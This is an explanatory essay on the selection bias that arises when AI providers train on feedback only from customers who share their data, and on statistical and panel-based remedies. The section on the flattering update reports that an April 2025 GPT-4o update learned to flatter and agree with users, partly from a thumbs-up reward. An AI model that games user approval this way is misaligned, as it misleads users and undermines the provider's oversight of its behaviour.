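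Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In September Anthropic partly reversed the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system, designed with more than 100 customers, in which customers can store the text in cloud storage that they control and encrypt with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the text for serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

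Thirty-day storage is still the default. As of late November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for their internal business applications. The offer does not mention the Mythos models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the new system entered public beta the same month. The system's warnings contain no prompts or answers, staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

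OpenAI has built a similar system called Private Safety Processing. It sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal but no text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI also reserves the right to deny particular customers zero retention on particular models after notifying them in writing.

Systems that scan for misuse could alert a bank that someone had stolen its credentials, or that an agent was breaking into a database. They aren't built to notice that the agent has started asking fewer questions before it edits a file, because that isn't misuse. A provider could in principle use the same software to scan for such changes and collect only totals. But it would need its customers' agreement, and many accepted the scanning because it was for safety.

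The June rule also created a new selection effect. Companies that refused storage stayed on older models, so the new models' 30-day logs left out some of the most cautious customers. A provider that treated those logs as representative of all business use would have made a milder version of the mistake of treating sharers as typical.

### Estimating satisfaction from biased ratings

Even a provider that can see every conversation can have trouble working out how many users are satisfied. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco, tests this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from various models. They took 20,000 answers to 5,000 prompts and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory. Software sorted about half of the prompts into 18 topics and discarded the rest, which didn't fit any topic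 well.

They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate. All the ratings were honest. The true satisfaction rate was 62.5%, but a simple average of the ratings gave 26.2%. Adjusting for how often people rated in each topic, so that each topic counted according to its real share of traffic, raised the estimate only to 37.9%.

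The correction falls short because, as in the earlier example of 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, the same counts fit many levels of satisfaction. Let *q* be the fraction of users who are satisfied, *r* the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and κ how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to leave one. Out of *n* interactions, the provider expects

$$\text{thumbs-up} = n\,q\,r, \qquad \text{thumbs-down} = n\,(1-q)\,\kappa\,r.$$

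It has two counts and three unknowns. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$q = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \text{thumbs-down}/\text{thumbs-up}}.$$

Suppose a provider receives twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, and dissatisfied users are κ times as likely to rate as satisfied users. If both groups are equally likely to rate (κ = 1), 33% of users are satisfied. If κ is 2.5, 56% are satisfied, and if κ is 6, 75% are. More ratings would let the provider estimate the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up more precisely, but would not help it estimate κ.

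Morandi and Viswanathan address this problem with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions. They assumed that satisfied users rate roughly 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are roughly 2.5 times as likely to rate. They made no comparably specific assumption about satisfaction itself. The estimate rose to 54.8%, within 8 points of the true value. Four other Bayesian models without these assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points. The next table shows how the errors changed with the strength of the bias.

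| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to rate, at most | Error of the simple average | Error with prior knowledge of response rates |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 times | 18.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 times | 36.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 times | 43.0 points | 12.9 points |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the simple average as 25 to 43 points across this range, but its results give 2.5 and 18 points. The abstract's range for the model with prior knowledge, 4 to 13 points, does match the results. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, that model did worse than the simple average because its prior assumption about them was wrong.

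The prior beliefs also suited the simulation, because a response rate drawn evenly between 2% and 12% averages 7%, the figure the model started from. A real provider would have to guess its response rates from past counts and an assumption about average quality. The estimates were also imprecise. With the tenfold bias, the model gave a 95% range of 37.6% to 72.0% for satisfaction, so a provider could easily miss an update that lowered satisfaction by five points.

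Morandi and Viswanathan's method uses every interaction and the number on each topic, and lacks only the ratings. A provider may face a harder problem, because it may have no text from a zero-retention customer and so not know the topics either. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with the model's coding and 70% with its legal answers. Even if non-sharers are as satisfied as sharers with each subject, their overall satisfaction could be anywhere between 70% and 90%, depending on how they divide their use between the two.

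Without such assumptions, a provider can conclude almost nothing about customers as a whole from the sharers' data. In the file-deleting example, the provider could train on 11.2% of traffic. If it knew that customers were satisfied with exactly 80% of that traffic, and knew nothing about the rest, overall satisfaction could be as low as 9% or as high as 98%. Both extremes are implausible, but the provider can rule them out only from its general knowledge of its customers, not from their feedback.

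### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's checks missed the problem even though the company had plenty of data from ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks that the update passed.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory, the feature that carries information between conversations. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the flattery.

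Before release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users then tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not been asked to look for flattery in particular, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI weighed the good test results against the expert testers' unease and released the model.

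The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check partly because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up was likely to do well. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says that OpenAI would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also acknowledges that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

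OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. Both changes address the failure directly. OpenAI also said it might let interested users try new models early. That would bring in more opinions, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot are probably even less like a bank's staff than ordinary sharers.

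OpenAI noticed the problem within days because it affected a huge number of people whose conversations and reactions it could see. User complaints also prompted the investigation that uncovered ChatGPT's goblins. If an update had made the model too agreeable only when it reviewed contracts for law firms with zero data retention, OpenAI would have had little to monitor that weekend except usage counts and its support inbox.

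### Automated judges

A provider that can't read non-sharers' conversations could write realistic imitations of them, such as coding tasks a bank might send, and have another model compare the answers from the old and new versions of the shared model. This costs little to run, and no customer has to reveal anything. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) shows that a model can miss mistakes that a customer would notice.

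The researchers took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model plant an error in each in four different ways. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses the words that limit it to inactive ones, so it would delete every account. Other models then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with simulated feedback that explained the problem and once without. A strong model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. A small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

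Don-Yehiya and colleagues then gave pairs of improved answers to a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and looked at the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error. The judge should have chosen that answer every time, but it did so in 80.9% of cases for the small model and only 54.6% for the strong one. With feedback from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. They count a tie as a mistake, so the judge didn't always prefer the faulty answer when it failed to choose the good one.

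The figures from real conversations are less certain. A model labeled which answers had fixed the user's complaint, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human's (a score of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The agreement was 0.81 on the planted errors.

When an original answer and its faulty copy differed only in the planted errors, the judge preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. It had trouble when the two answers also differed in other ways, and it tended to reward improvements in style over repairs to the content. Two versions of a commercial model usually differ in wording and layout on almost every question, so a provider comparing them would face the same difficulty.

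The judge also did better when it was much more capable than the model whose answers it judged. Newer models should make better judges than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a provider checking its best model may not have a much stronger one to use as the judge. An automated judge is therefore most useful for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the code runs or whether the agent asked before deleting a file. The provider can't use it to find out whether a bank wanted the agent to ask.

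### A panel of non-sharers

The most direct way to find out is to pay some non-sharers to try both versions. A workable panel could run as follows.

1. The provider uses its billing records to draw a random sample of customers who don't share, with enough from each important group, such as banks and hospitals. It asks the companies for permission and pays them or their staff for the time.
2. Participants do their normal work with the old and new versions. The system picks a version at random for each task and doesn't tell them which one it is.
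3. After each task, they say whether they were satisfied and whether the model did anything that they would have wanted it to ask about first.
4. The provider receives the answers to these questions and the version used. The conversations stay with the customer, and the provider doesn't train on them.
5. A panel of sharers does the same thing over the same weeks.

Suppose that 80% of tasks satisfied non-sharers before the update and 75% do afterwards. The provider wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of ratings it needs for each version is

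$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.80 - 0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. About 110 people could supply enough ratings by using each version for ten tasks. Detecting smaller changes takes far more ratings.

| Satisfaction falls from 80% to | Ratings needed per version |
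|---|---|
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,100 |
| 78% | about 6,500 |

The calculation assumes that the ratings are independent, but ten ratings from one strict engineer provide less information than one rating from each of ten people. If half the participants used only the old version and half only the new one, a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's ratings would multiply the number of ratings needed by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 2,100 per version. Letting everyone use both versions avoids most of this problem, since a strict engineer will be strict with both.

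If banks supplied a fifth of the 1,100 ratings, the panel could reliably detect a drop in their satisfaction from 80% only if it fell to about 68% or lower. A provider that cares about banks in particular needs about 1,100 ratings per version from banks alone.

A provider that updates its model every five hours, as in Cursor's cycle, could not run such a panel for every update. It could instead keep an old version and compare it with the current one every three months, a period that might include more than 400 updates. This comparison would also catch a slow drift in which no single update did enough harm to notice.

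The panel would also have a selection problem, because companies can refuse to take part. If satisfaction fell by 5 points at the 30% of invited companies that joined and by 10 points at the rest, the panel would show a drop of 5 points, when the average drop across all invited companies was 8.5. The provider can at least use its billing records to check whether the companies that refused are larger than those that joined, or slower to adopt new versions.

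Even a small panel would let the provider check an estimate based on sharers, which better statistics can't do. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest a similar check for their own estimates, using an "anchor set", a small number of interactions whose quality people have judged directly. If the provider estimated that 80% of non-sharers' tasks went well and the panel rated 70% as going well, the provider would know roughly how far off the estimate was.

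### Finding the cause

A fall in non-sharers' satisfaction might have a cause other than selective sharing. The update might have been worse for everyone, or the customers' work might have become harder. Using both versions in the same weeks controls for changes in the work, and the panel of sharers helps show whether the update was worse for everyone. If satisfaction rises among sharers and falls among non-sharers, the update has probably favoured sharers.

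An update usually changes many things at once, so several reasons are still possible. The GPT-4o update combined new feedback, memory changes and fresher data, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports training a version without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery went away. To isolate the effect of feedback, the provider would have to train versions that start from the same model and differ only in the feedback they learn from. The percentages below are invented.

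| Feedback used in training | Non-sharers satisfied if selective sharing is the cause | Non-sharers satisfied if this kind of feedback is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| From customers who share | 75% | 75% |
| The same amount, from a representative group | 81% | 75% |

A provider that trained only the versions in the top two rows would learn that the feedback did harm, but not whether it did harm because the wrong people had supplied it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might favour flattery no matter who gives them. OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favour agreeable answers suggests this. If so, persuading banks to give ratings too would not have helped.

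The version in the bottom row is the hardest to train, because it needs feedback from people who have refused to give any. Some panel members might let the provider use their ratings and conversations to train a test version that it never releases. Companies with zero retention would be the least likely to agree, even though the provider knows least about them.

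## How far a provider can correct the skew

A provider that knows its sharers are unrepresentative can correct part of the skew without new data by giving more weight to data from the kinds of customers who share least. Customers who share nothing are harder to help. To learn what they want, the provider has to pay some of them to answer questions or find a way to learn from their data without seeing it. Otherwise, it can only limit how much other people's feedback changes the model they use.

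### Weighting by the sharing rate

Inverse-probability weighting counts each shared example by one divided by its chance of being shared. If ordinary companies share one interaction in 50, each shared one has to stand for itself and 49 others. Suppose interaction *i* has loss $\ell_i$ and a chance $p_i$ of being shared, and $R_i$ is 1 if the provider may train on it and 0 if not. The weighted average over *N* interactions is

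$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i\,\ell_i}{p_i}.$$

On average $R_i$ equals $p_i$, so the two cancel and each interaction contributes its own loss, as if everyone had shared. This works only if every $p_i$ is above zero and the shared interactions in each group are typical of that group.

The next table applies the method to 100,000 interactions from the file-deleting example.

| Customers | Interactions | Shared | Weight | Weighted total | Want the agent to act |
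|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Ordinary companies | 60,000 | 1,200 | 50 | 60,000 | 18,000 |
| Regulated firms | 20,000 | 0 | None | 0 | Unknown |

In the weighted data, 34,000 of the 80,000 requests, or 42.5%, favour acting without asking. That is exactly right for the two groups that share data, and much better than the unweighted 74.6%. But regulated firms share no examples, so there is nothing to weight for them. The figure for all traffic could be anywhere from 34%, if none of their requests favour acting, to 54%, if all of them do. The true figure is 36%, but the provider can't tell whether a majority of requests favour acting. Preference tuning would widen this range. With the earlier starting model and a β of 0.25, the agent would act without asking 6.6% of the time at the bottom of the range and 65.5% at the top.

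Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. Suppose an unwanted question does a user 1 unit of harm and an unwanted deletion does *k* units. If a fraction *p* of requests favour acting, always asking does an average of *p* units of harm per request, and always acting does *k*(1 − *p*). Even if *p* is 54%, asking does less harm whenever *k* is above 0.54/0.46, or about 1.2. Losing files is surely more than 1.2 times as bad as an unwanted question, so the provider could make the agent ask without knowing what regulated firms want. The range would be less helpful for choosing the length of an answer, where mistakes in either direction are about equally bad.

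Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative is

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(10{,}000 \times 2 + 1{,}200 \times 50)^2}{10{,}000 \times 2^2 + 1{,}200 \times 50^2} \approx 2{,}100.$$

The provider has 11,200 shared examples but only about 2,100 examples' worth of information. Capping the weights at 10 would raise the second number to 6,400, but it would also move the estimate back up to 61%.

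Large weights magnify other errors too. If 40% of requests from the companies that share data favoured acting, compared with 30% of requests from all ordinary companies, the weighted estimate would rise from 42.5% to 50%. A rating from a fake company account would count as much as 25 ratings from small developers.

No large provider is publicly known to weight customer feedback this way, although any of them could calculate such weights from the traffic counts they already keep.

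### Separating consent from participation

Morishita proposes a federated learning method, FedIPW, that estimates the probabilities of consent and participation separately and divides each device's update by their product. The consent estimate uses only facts from before the decision, such as region or device type. The participation estimate can also use later facts, such as battery level. A single combined estimate might use today's battery level to explain why someone enrolled months ago. For a chatbot, industry and plan might predict consent, and conversation length might help predict whether the user rates an answer.

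The provider needs information about the people who refused in order to estimate the chance of consent. If it has only overall totals, it can use calibration, which adjusts the sharers' weights until the weighted data match those totals. If 30% of a provider's traffic came from Europe but only 10% of its shared data did, calibration would give the European examples enough weight to make up 30%. Calibration requires at least some examples of each kind, so it can't correct for the absence of regulated firms if none of them shared data.

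Morishita proves that errors in the weights leave a lasting excess loss that is at most of the order

$$\frac{\epsilon^2 G^2}{\mu},$$

where ε is the largest relative error in the weights, *G* measures how much the clients disagree about which way to change the model, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. For example, suppose that one customer wants a setting of +1 and another wants −1, and that each one's loss is the squared distance from the setting it wants. Equal weights produce a setting of 0. If the provider mistakenly uses weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the setting will be 0.1, and the average loss will be 0.01 above its minimum. Doubling the weighting error quadruples the excess to 0.04, and so does doubling the distance between what the two customers want.

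The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models don't have, and weights that are off by no more than 50%. If a provider corrected for participation but ignored consent, its weights for the ordinary companies in the example would be off by 98%.

Morishita tested FedIPW on simulated clients training a simple classifier. Ordinary averaging settled at a noticeably higher loss than necessary. Correcting for participation alone removed part of the excess loss, and FedIPW came close to the result obtained with the true probabilities. Calibration also removed much of the excess when the totals were accurate, but became unreliable when they were too noisy. The simulation suited calibration because the facts that determined who enrolled also explained much of how the clients' data differed.

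### When dissatisfied customers opt out

Weights based on industry and plan can't correct for customers who opt out because they dislike the model. Goetze and colleagues designed a system called FLOSS for this situation. It prompts all users to report whether they will take part in training and how satisfied they are, then estimates how the chance of taking part depends on satisfaction. But people who don't take part may not report their satisfaction either.

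FLOSS gets around this with a "shadow variable", whose value the provider must know for everyone. The variable must be related to satisfaction and, once other known facts are taken into account, affect sharing only through satisfaction. Goetze and colleagues suggest a device's processing power, which may affect the kind of data it handles without affecting whether it responds.

An AI provider could create a shadow variable by randomly assigning customers to two versions of its model. The numbers below are invented.

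| Version | Customers | Satisfied sharers | Dissatisfied sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 40 |
| B | 1,000 | 300 | 80 |

Suppose a satisfied customer shares with probability *a* and a dissatisfied one with probability *b*, whichever version they have. Dividing the number of sharers of each kind by these probabilities must give 1,000 customers for each version:

$$\frac{400}{a} + \frac{40}{b} = 1{,}000, \qquad \frac{300}{a} + \frac{80}{b} = 1{,}000.$$

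The solution is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2. Version A therefore satisfied 800 of its 1,000 customers (80%) and version B satisfied 600 of its 1,000 (60%), compared with 91% and 79% among sharers alone. The provider can correct for this by giving satisfied sharers a weight of 2 and dissatisfied ones a weight of 5. With only one version, it would have had one equation and two unknowns. The same method could help with sparse ratings, where the provider doesn't know how much more likely dissatisfied users are to click.

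The answer would be wrong if version B also came with a new privacy notice that put people off sharing. FLOSS also assumes that the contents of customers' data affect sharing only by affecting satisfaction. A law firm that is satisfied with the model but withholds its clients' secrets breaks this assumption, and the provider can never observe data from a company whose contract rules out sharing.

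Goetze and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with a simple yes-or-no classifier. As the number of users grew, the classifier's accuracy approached what it would have been with everyone's data. The researchers think the approach applies equally well to generative models but have not tested it on one. No AI provider is publicly known to use FLOSS or FedIPW.

### Protecting the worst-served group

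A provider that doesn't know the right mix of customers can train for the worst possible one. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) proposes minimising

$$\max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(\theta),$$

where $L_k$ is group *k*'s average loss and the λs are weights that add up to 1. The worst mix puts all the weight on whichever group has the highest loss. Training alternates between raising the weights of badly served groups and updating the model. The provider needs data from each group, but doesn't need to know how much traffic each one sends.

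Ro, Chen and colleagues at Google tried a version of this on Gboard, the company's phone keyboard, in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021). They trained a Spanish language model on about 141 million sentences from 1.5 million devices. The table gives the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely candidates it has for the next word, so lower is better.

| Training method | Argentina | Other Latin American countries | United States |
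|---|---|---|---|
| All data, treated alike | 56.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
| Argentine data only | 55.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| Extra weight for the worst-served group | 53.4 | 60.6 | 52.2 |

Argentina had the worst results under ordinary training. The new method gave it better results than either ordinary training or training on Argentine data alone. Ro and colleagues present this as a success, but both other groups lost far more than Argentina gained, and the highest perplexity in any group rose from 56.0 to 60.6. Ordinary training therefore did better here by the standard of protecting whoever is worst off. On posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the method lowered the worst group's perplexity from 53.1 to 52.7 but raised perplexity on the easier posts from 43.4 to 52.7.

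When groups want opposite things, protecting the worst-served group can make the model mediocre for everyone. In the file-deleting example, most small developers want the agent to act and most ordinary companies want it to ask. The policy that does best for whichever group it serves worse is to act on a random half of requests and ask on the rest, which gives each group what it wants 50% of the time. An agent that always asked would do what the customer wants on 64% of all requests, but on only 20% of those from small developers.

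Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to direct preference optimisation in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary preference tuning, their method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. In simulations, weighting by group size helped only when the groups differed in size, while their method also helped when one group's preferences were harder to learn. They acknowledge that their method can lower average performance, and describe a setting that trades off average against worst-case performance.

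These methods also struggle when the worst-served group supplies little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested an existing method that trains a separate reward model for each group and maximises the lowest reward. In their experiment with film reviews, the majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority, whereas ordinary companies in the file-deleting example supply 11% of the shared data. The paper's alternative uses everyone's data to learn which features of an answer people care about, and each group's own data to learn how much that group cares about each one. It won up to 20% more comparisons than the older method.

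A provider cannot correct for a group that shares no data. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still assumes that the population is some unknown mix of the participating clients, so if no banks participate, none of the possible mixes will include a bank.

### Training on a paid panel

A panel of non-sharers can help correct the model as well as test it, if its members let the provider train on their answers. Suppose the provider asks 400 people, each at a different regulated firm, whether they would want the agent to act without asking on a typical request, and 10% say yes. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Because these firms send a fifth of the traffic, they add only about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the overall estimate, where previously the provider had a 20-point range. The new estimate is

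$$0.8 \times 42.5\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 36\%.$$

The 400 answers represent 20,000 interactions, so each gets a weight of 50, the same as an example from an ordinary company. The last column below uses the earlier starting model and a β of 0.25.

| Data used | Estimated to want the agent to act | Tuned agent acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data, no weights | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Shared data, weights capped at 10 | 61.3% | 86.2% |
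| Shared data, full weights | 42.5% | 23.0% |
| Full weights and the panel | 36% | 9.1% |

Four hundred answers can settle one question about one behaviour, but a provider would need far more to train a model on many behaviours. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset on that scale, which Meta collected and published for others to use. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. If each comparison took two minutes and people were paid 60 dollars an hour, a dataset of this size would cost about 470,000 dollars. A large provider could afford that, but specialists such as hospital lawyers would charge more.

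Zhang and colleagues also found that a representative panel isn't enough if people have to choose between answers that are too similar. In a survey, 15,000 people chose among answers that the researchers had written to reflect different values, and their choices varied widely. The answers that 21 language models usually gave in English matched only 41% of those preferences. When a model wrote four candidate answers in the normal way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking it for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Standard training methods learned people's preferences poorly from the first kind of set and much better from the second. A panel of bank employees would have the same problem if every candidate answer showed the agent deleting files immediately, because nobody could choose an answer in which it asks first.

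Meta balanced its dataset by age, gender and ethnicity, but that doesn't make the dataset representative of an AI provider's customers. To get a representative sample, a provider would have to recruit customers by industry and type of use, and some companies would refuse. Anthropic has surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, and weighted the results to represent the public. The survey avoids relying on Anthropic's own users, but it measures attitudes toward AI, so a provider can learn little from it about how an agent should handle an insurer's files.

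### Learning without seeing the data

Some companies that won't send a provider their conversations might agree to a more private method such as federated learning, which would keep the data on their own servers. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the result reveals very little about any one person. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* reports that Google had used both to train and deploy more than fifteen keyboard models by 2023. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes adding synthetic text to this process. Apple also combines differential privacy with synthetic data to learn overall trends in how people use its AI features without learning what any one person writes.

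Randomised response is one of the simplest forms of differential privacy. Suppose software at each bank records whether a user wanted the agent to act without asking. It reports the true answer three-quarters of the time and the opposite answer the rest of the time, so no single report is reliable. If 10% of users wanted the agent to act, the provider would receive

$$0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 30\%$$

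positive reports, and could work backwards to 10%. But the noise means that it needs about nine times as many reports for the same precision, or roughly 3,700 to match the panel of 400. The cost is highest for small groups, which often include the customers the provider knows least about.

Private learning still requires consent. Apple collects these trends only from people who opt in to sharing analytics, and Google gives Gboard users a setting called "Improve for everyone". Goetze and colleagues assume that someone who opts out also withholds the updates calculated from their data. A bank that refuses ordinary sharing might accept private learning, which would raise the sharing rate, but the banks that agree may still differ from the ones that refuse.

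The size of commercial models is another obstacle. A phone keyboard uses a small model, while a full update to Composer 2, with its trillion weights, would take up about a terabyte per customer. It would be more practical for customers to send totals, such as how often users reversed an agent's edits, or updates to a small set of added weights. Combining customers' updates before the provider sees them protects privacy, but it also makes a poisoned update hard to trace to the account that sent it.

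The same protection can apply to a panel's answers. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) proposes training on groups' questionnaire answers under a formal privacy guarantee. Such a guarantee might reassure companies that are willing to answer questions but worry about what a model could reveal about them.

### Keeping lessons separate

Even if a bank refuses every form of sharing, a provider can protect it from some of what the model learns from others. One option is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the provider trains for one customer or group while leaving the shared weights unchanged. For example, an adapter could make the agent bolder for small developers without changing the bank's agent. An adapter a thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model would take up about a gigabyte, so 10,000 of them would take up 10 terabytes,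 compared with 10,000 terabytes for full copies of the model.

Giving each customer its own adapter would stop banks from benefiting when small developers teach the model something useful. The provider could therefore put lessons it can test, such as how to handle dates correctly, into the shared weights and keep preferences in the adapters. Many customers would have too little data for their own adapter, and an adapter trained on one version of the shared model might work badly with the next. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, now closed to new users, offered something similar to customer-specific adapters.

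The provider could instead keep one set of weights and label each training example with the group it came from. Ramesh and colleagues do this by adding the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds reward models that each represent one country's views. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that learning rewards separately for each group narrowed the gaps between the groups in a controlled experiment.

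Labelling data doesn't guarantee that a model will apply what it learns only in the context the label describes, as ChatGPT's goblins showed. A training penalty like the one Zhao and colleagues used might help. Labelling also doesn't help regulated firms that share no data, because their label never appears in training.

### Written rules

A provider can protect customers who share nothing by writing down what the model should do for them. For example, it could tell its agent to ask before deleting files unless the user has said otherwise, and train the agent to follow that rule. Small developers who found the questions annoying could turn them off. The provider doesn't need anyone's conversations to do this, but it has to anticipate the problem.

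OpenAI's version of this is the Model Spec, a public document that *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a mix of background values and explicit rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to questions on which people might reasonably disagree. A model's rankings of the same answers, based on the Spec, matched theirs about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of these disagreements but did not adopt other proposed changes.

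This gives people who don't share their data a say in how the model behaves, but the participants were not a sample of OpenAI's customers. All had to read English, and OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria introduced selection bias. The company also didn't ask participants about the final wording. Such an exercise could easily miss a bank's view on when an agent should delete files.

Reducing many people's opinions to a few rules can also erase minority views. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used criteria for good answers that participants in the same study had written and rated. Scores based on these criteria correctly predicted, a little over 60% of the time, which of two new answers a person would prefer. The shorter version of the criteria keeps up to four highly rated, compatible ones for each question. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects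 the dominant views among participants. They offer the criteria as a way to measure disagreement, not as a definition of correct behaviour.

A provider can train on public input more directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes collecting people's preferences on an online discussion platform, turning them into written principles, and fine-tuning a language model to follow those principles. Models still don't follow such principles perfectly. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the Spec significantly better than before, but that there was still "significant room for growth". For a rule about deleting files, the provider could at least check automatically whether the agent asked first.

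### Staying on an old version

Dated model versions, like those in OpenAI's API, let a bank test an update on its own work before switching. A provider could also keep customers who don't share data on the old version until a panel of similar customers has approved the new one.

Old versions miss later improvements, including security fixes, and each one costs money to keep running. If non-sharers stayed on old versions for long, the provider would also have even less evidence of how new versions worked for them. A provider that updated its model as often as Cursor does could realistically keep only a few versions running.

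Rolling back the model for everyone, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o, is faster but undoes whatever the update had improved. A provider can do this only after it notices a problem, and noticing could take a long time if the problem affects only customers with zero data retention.
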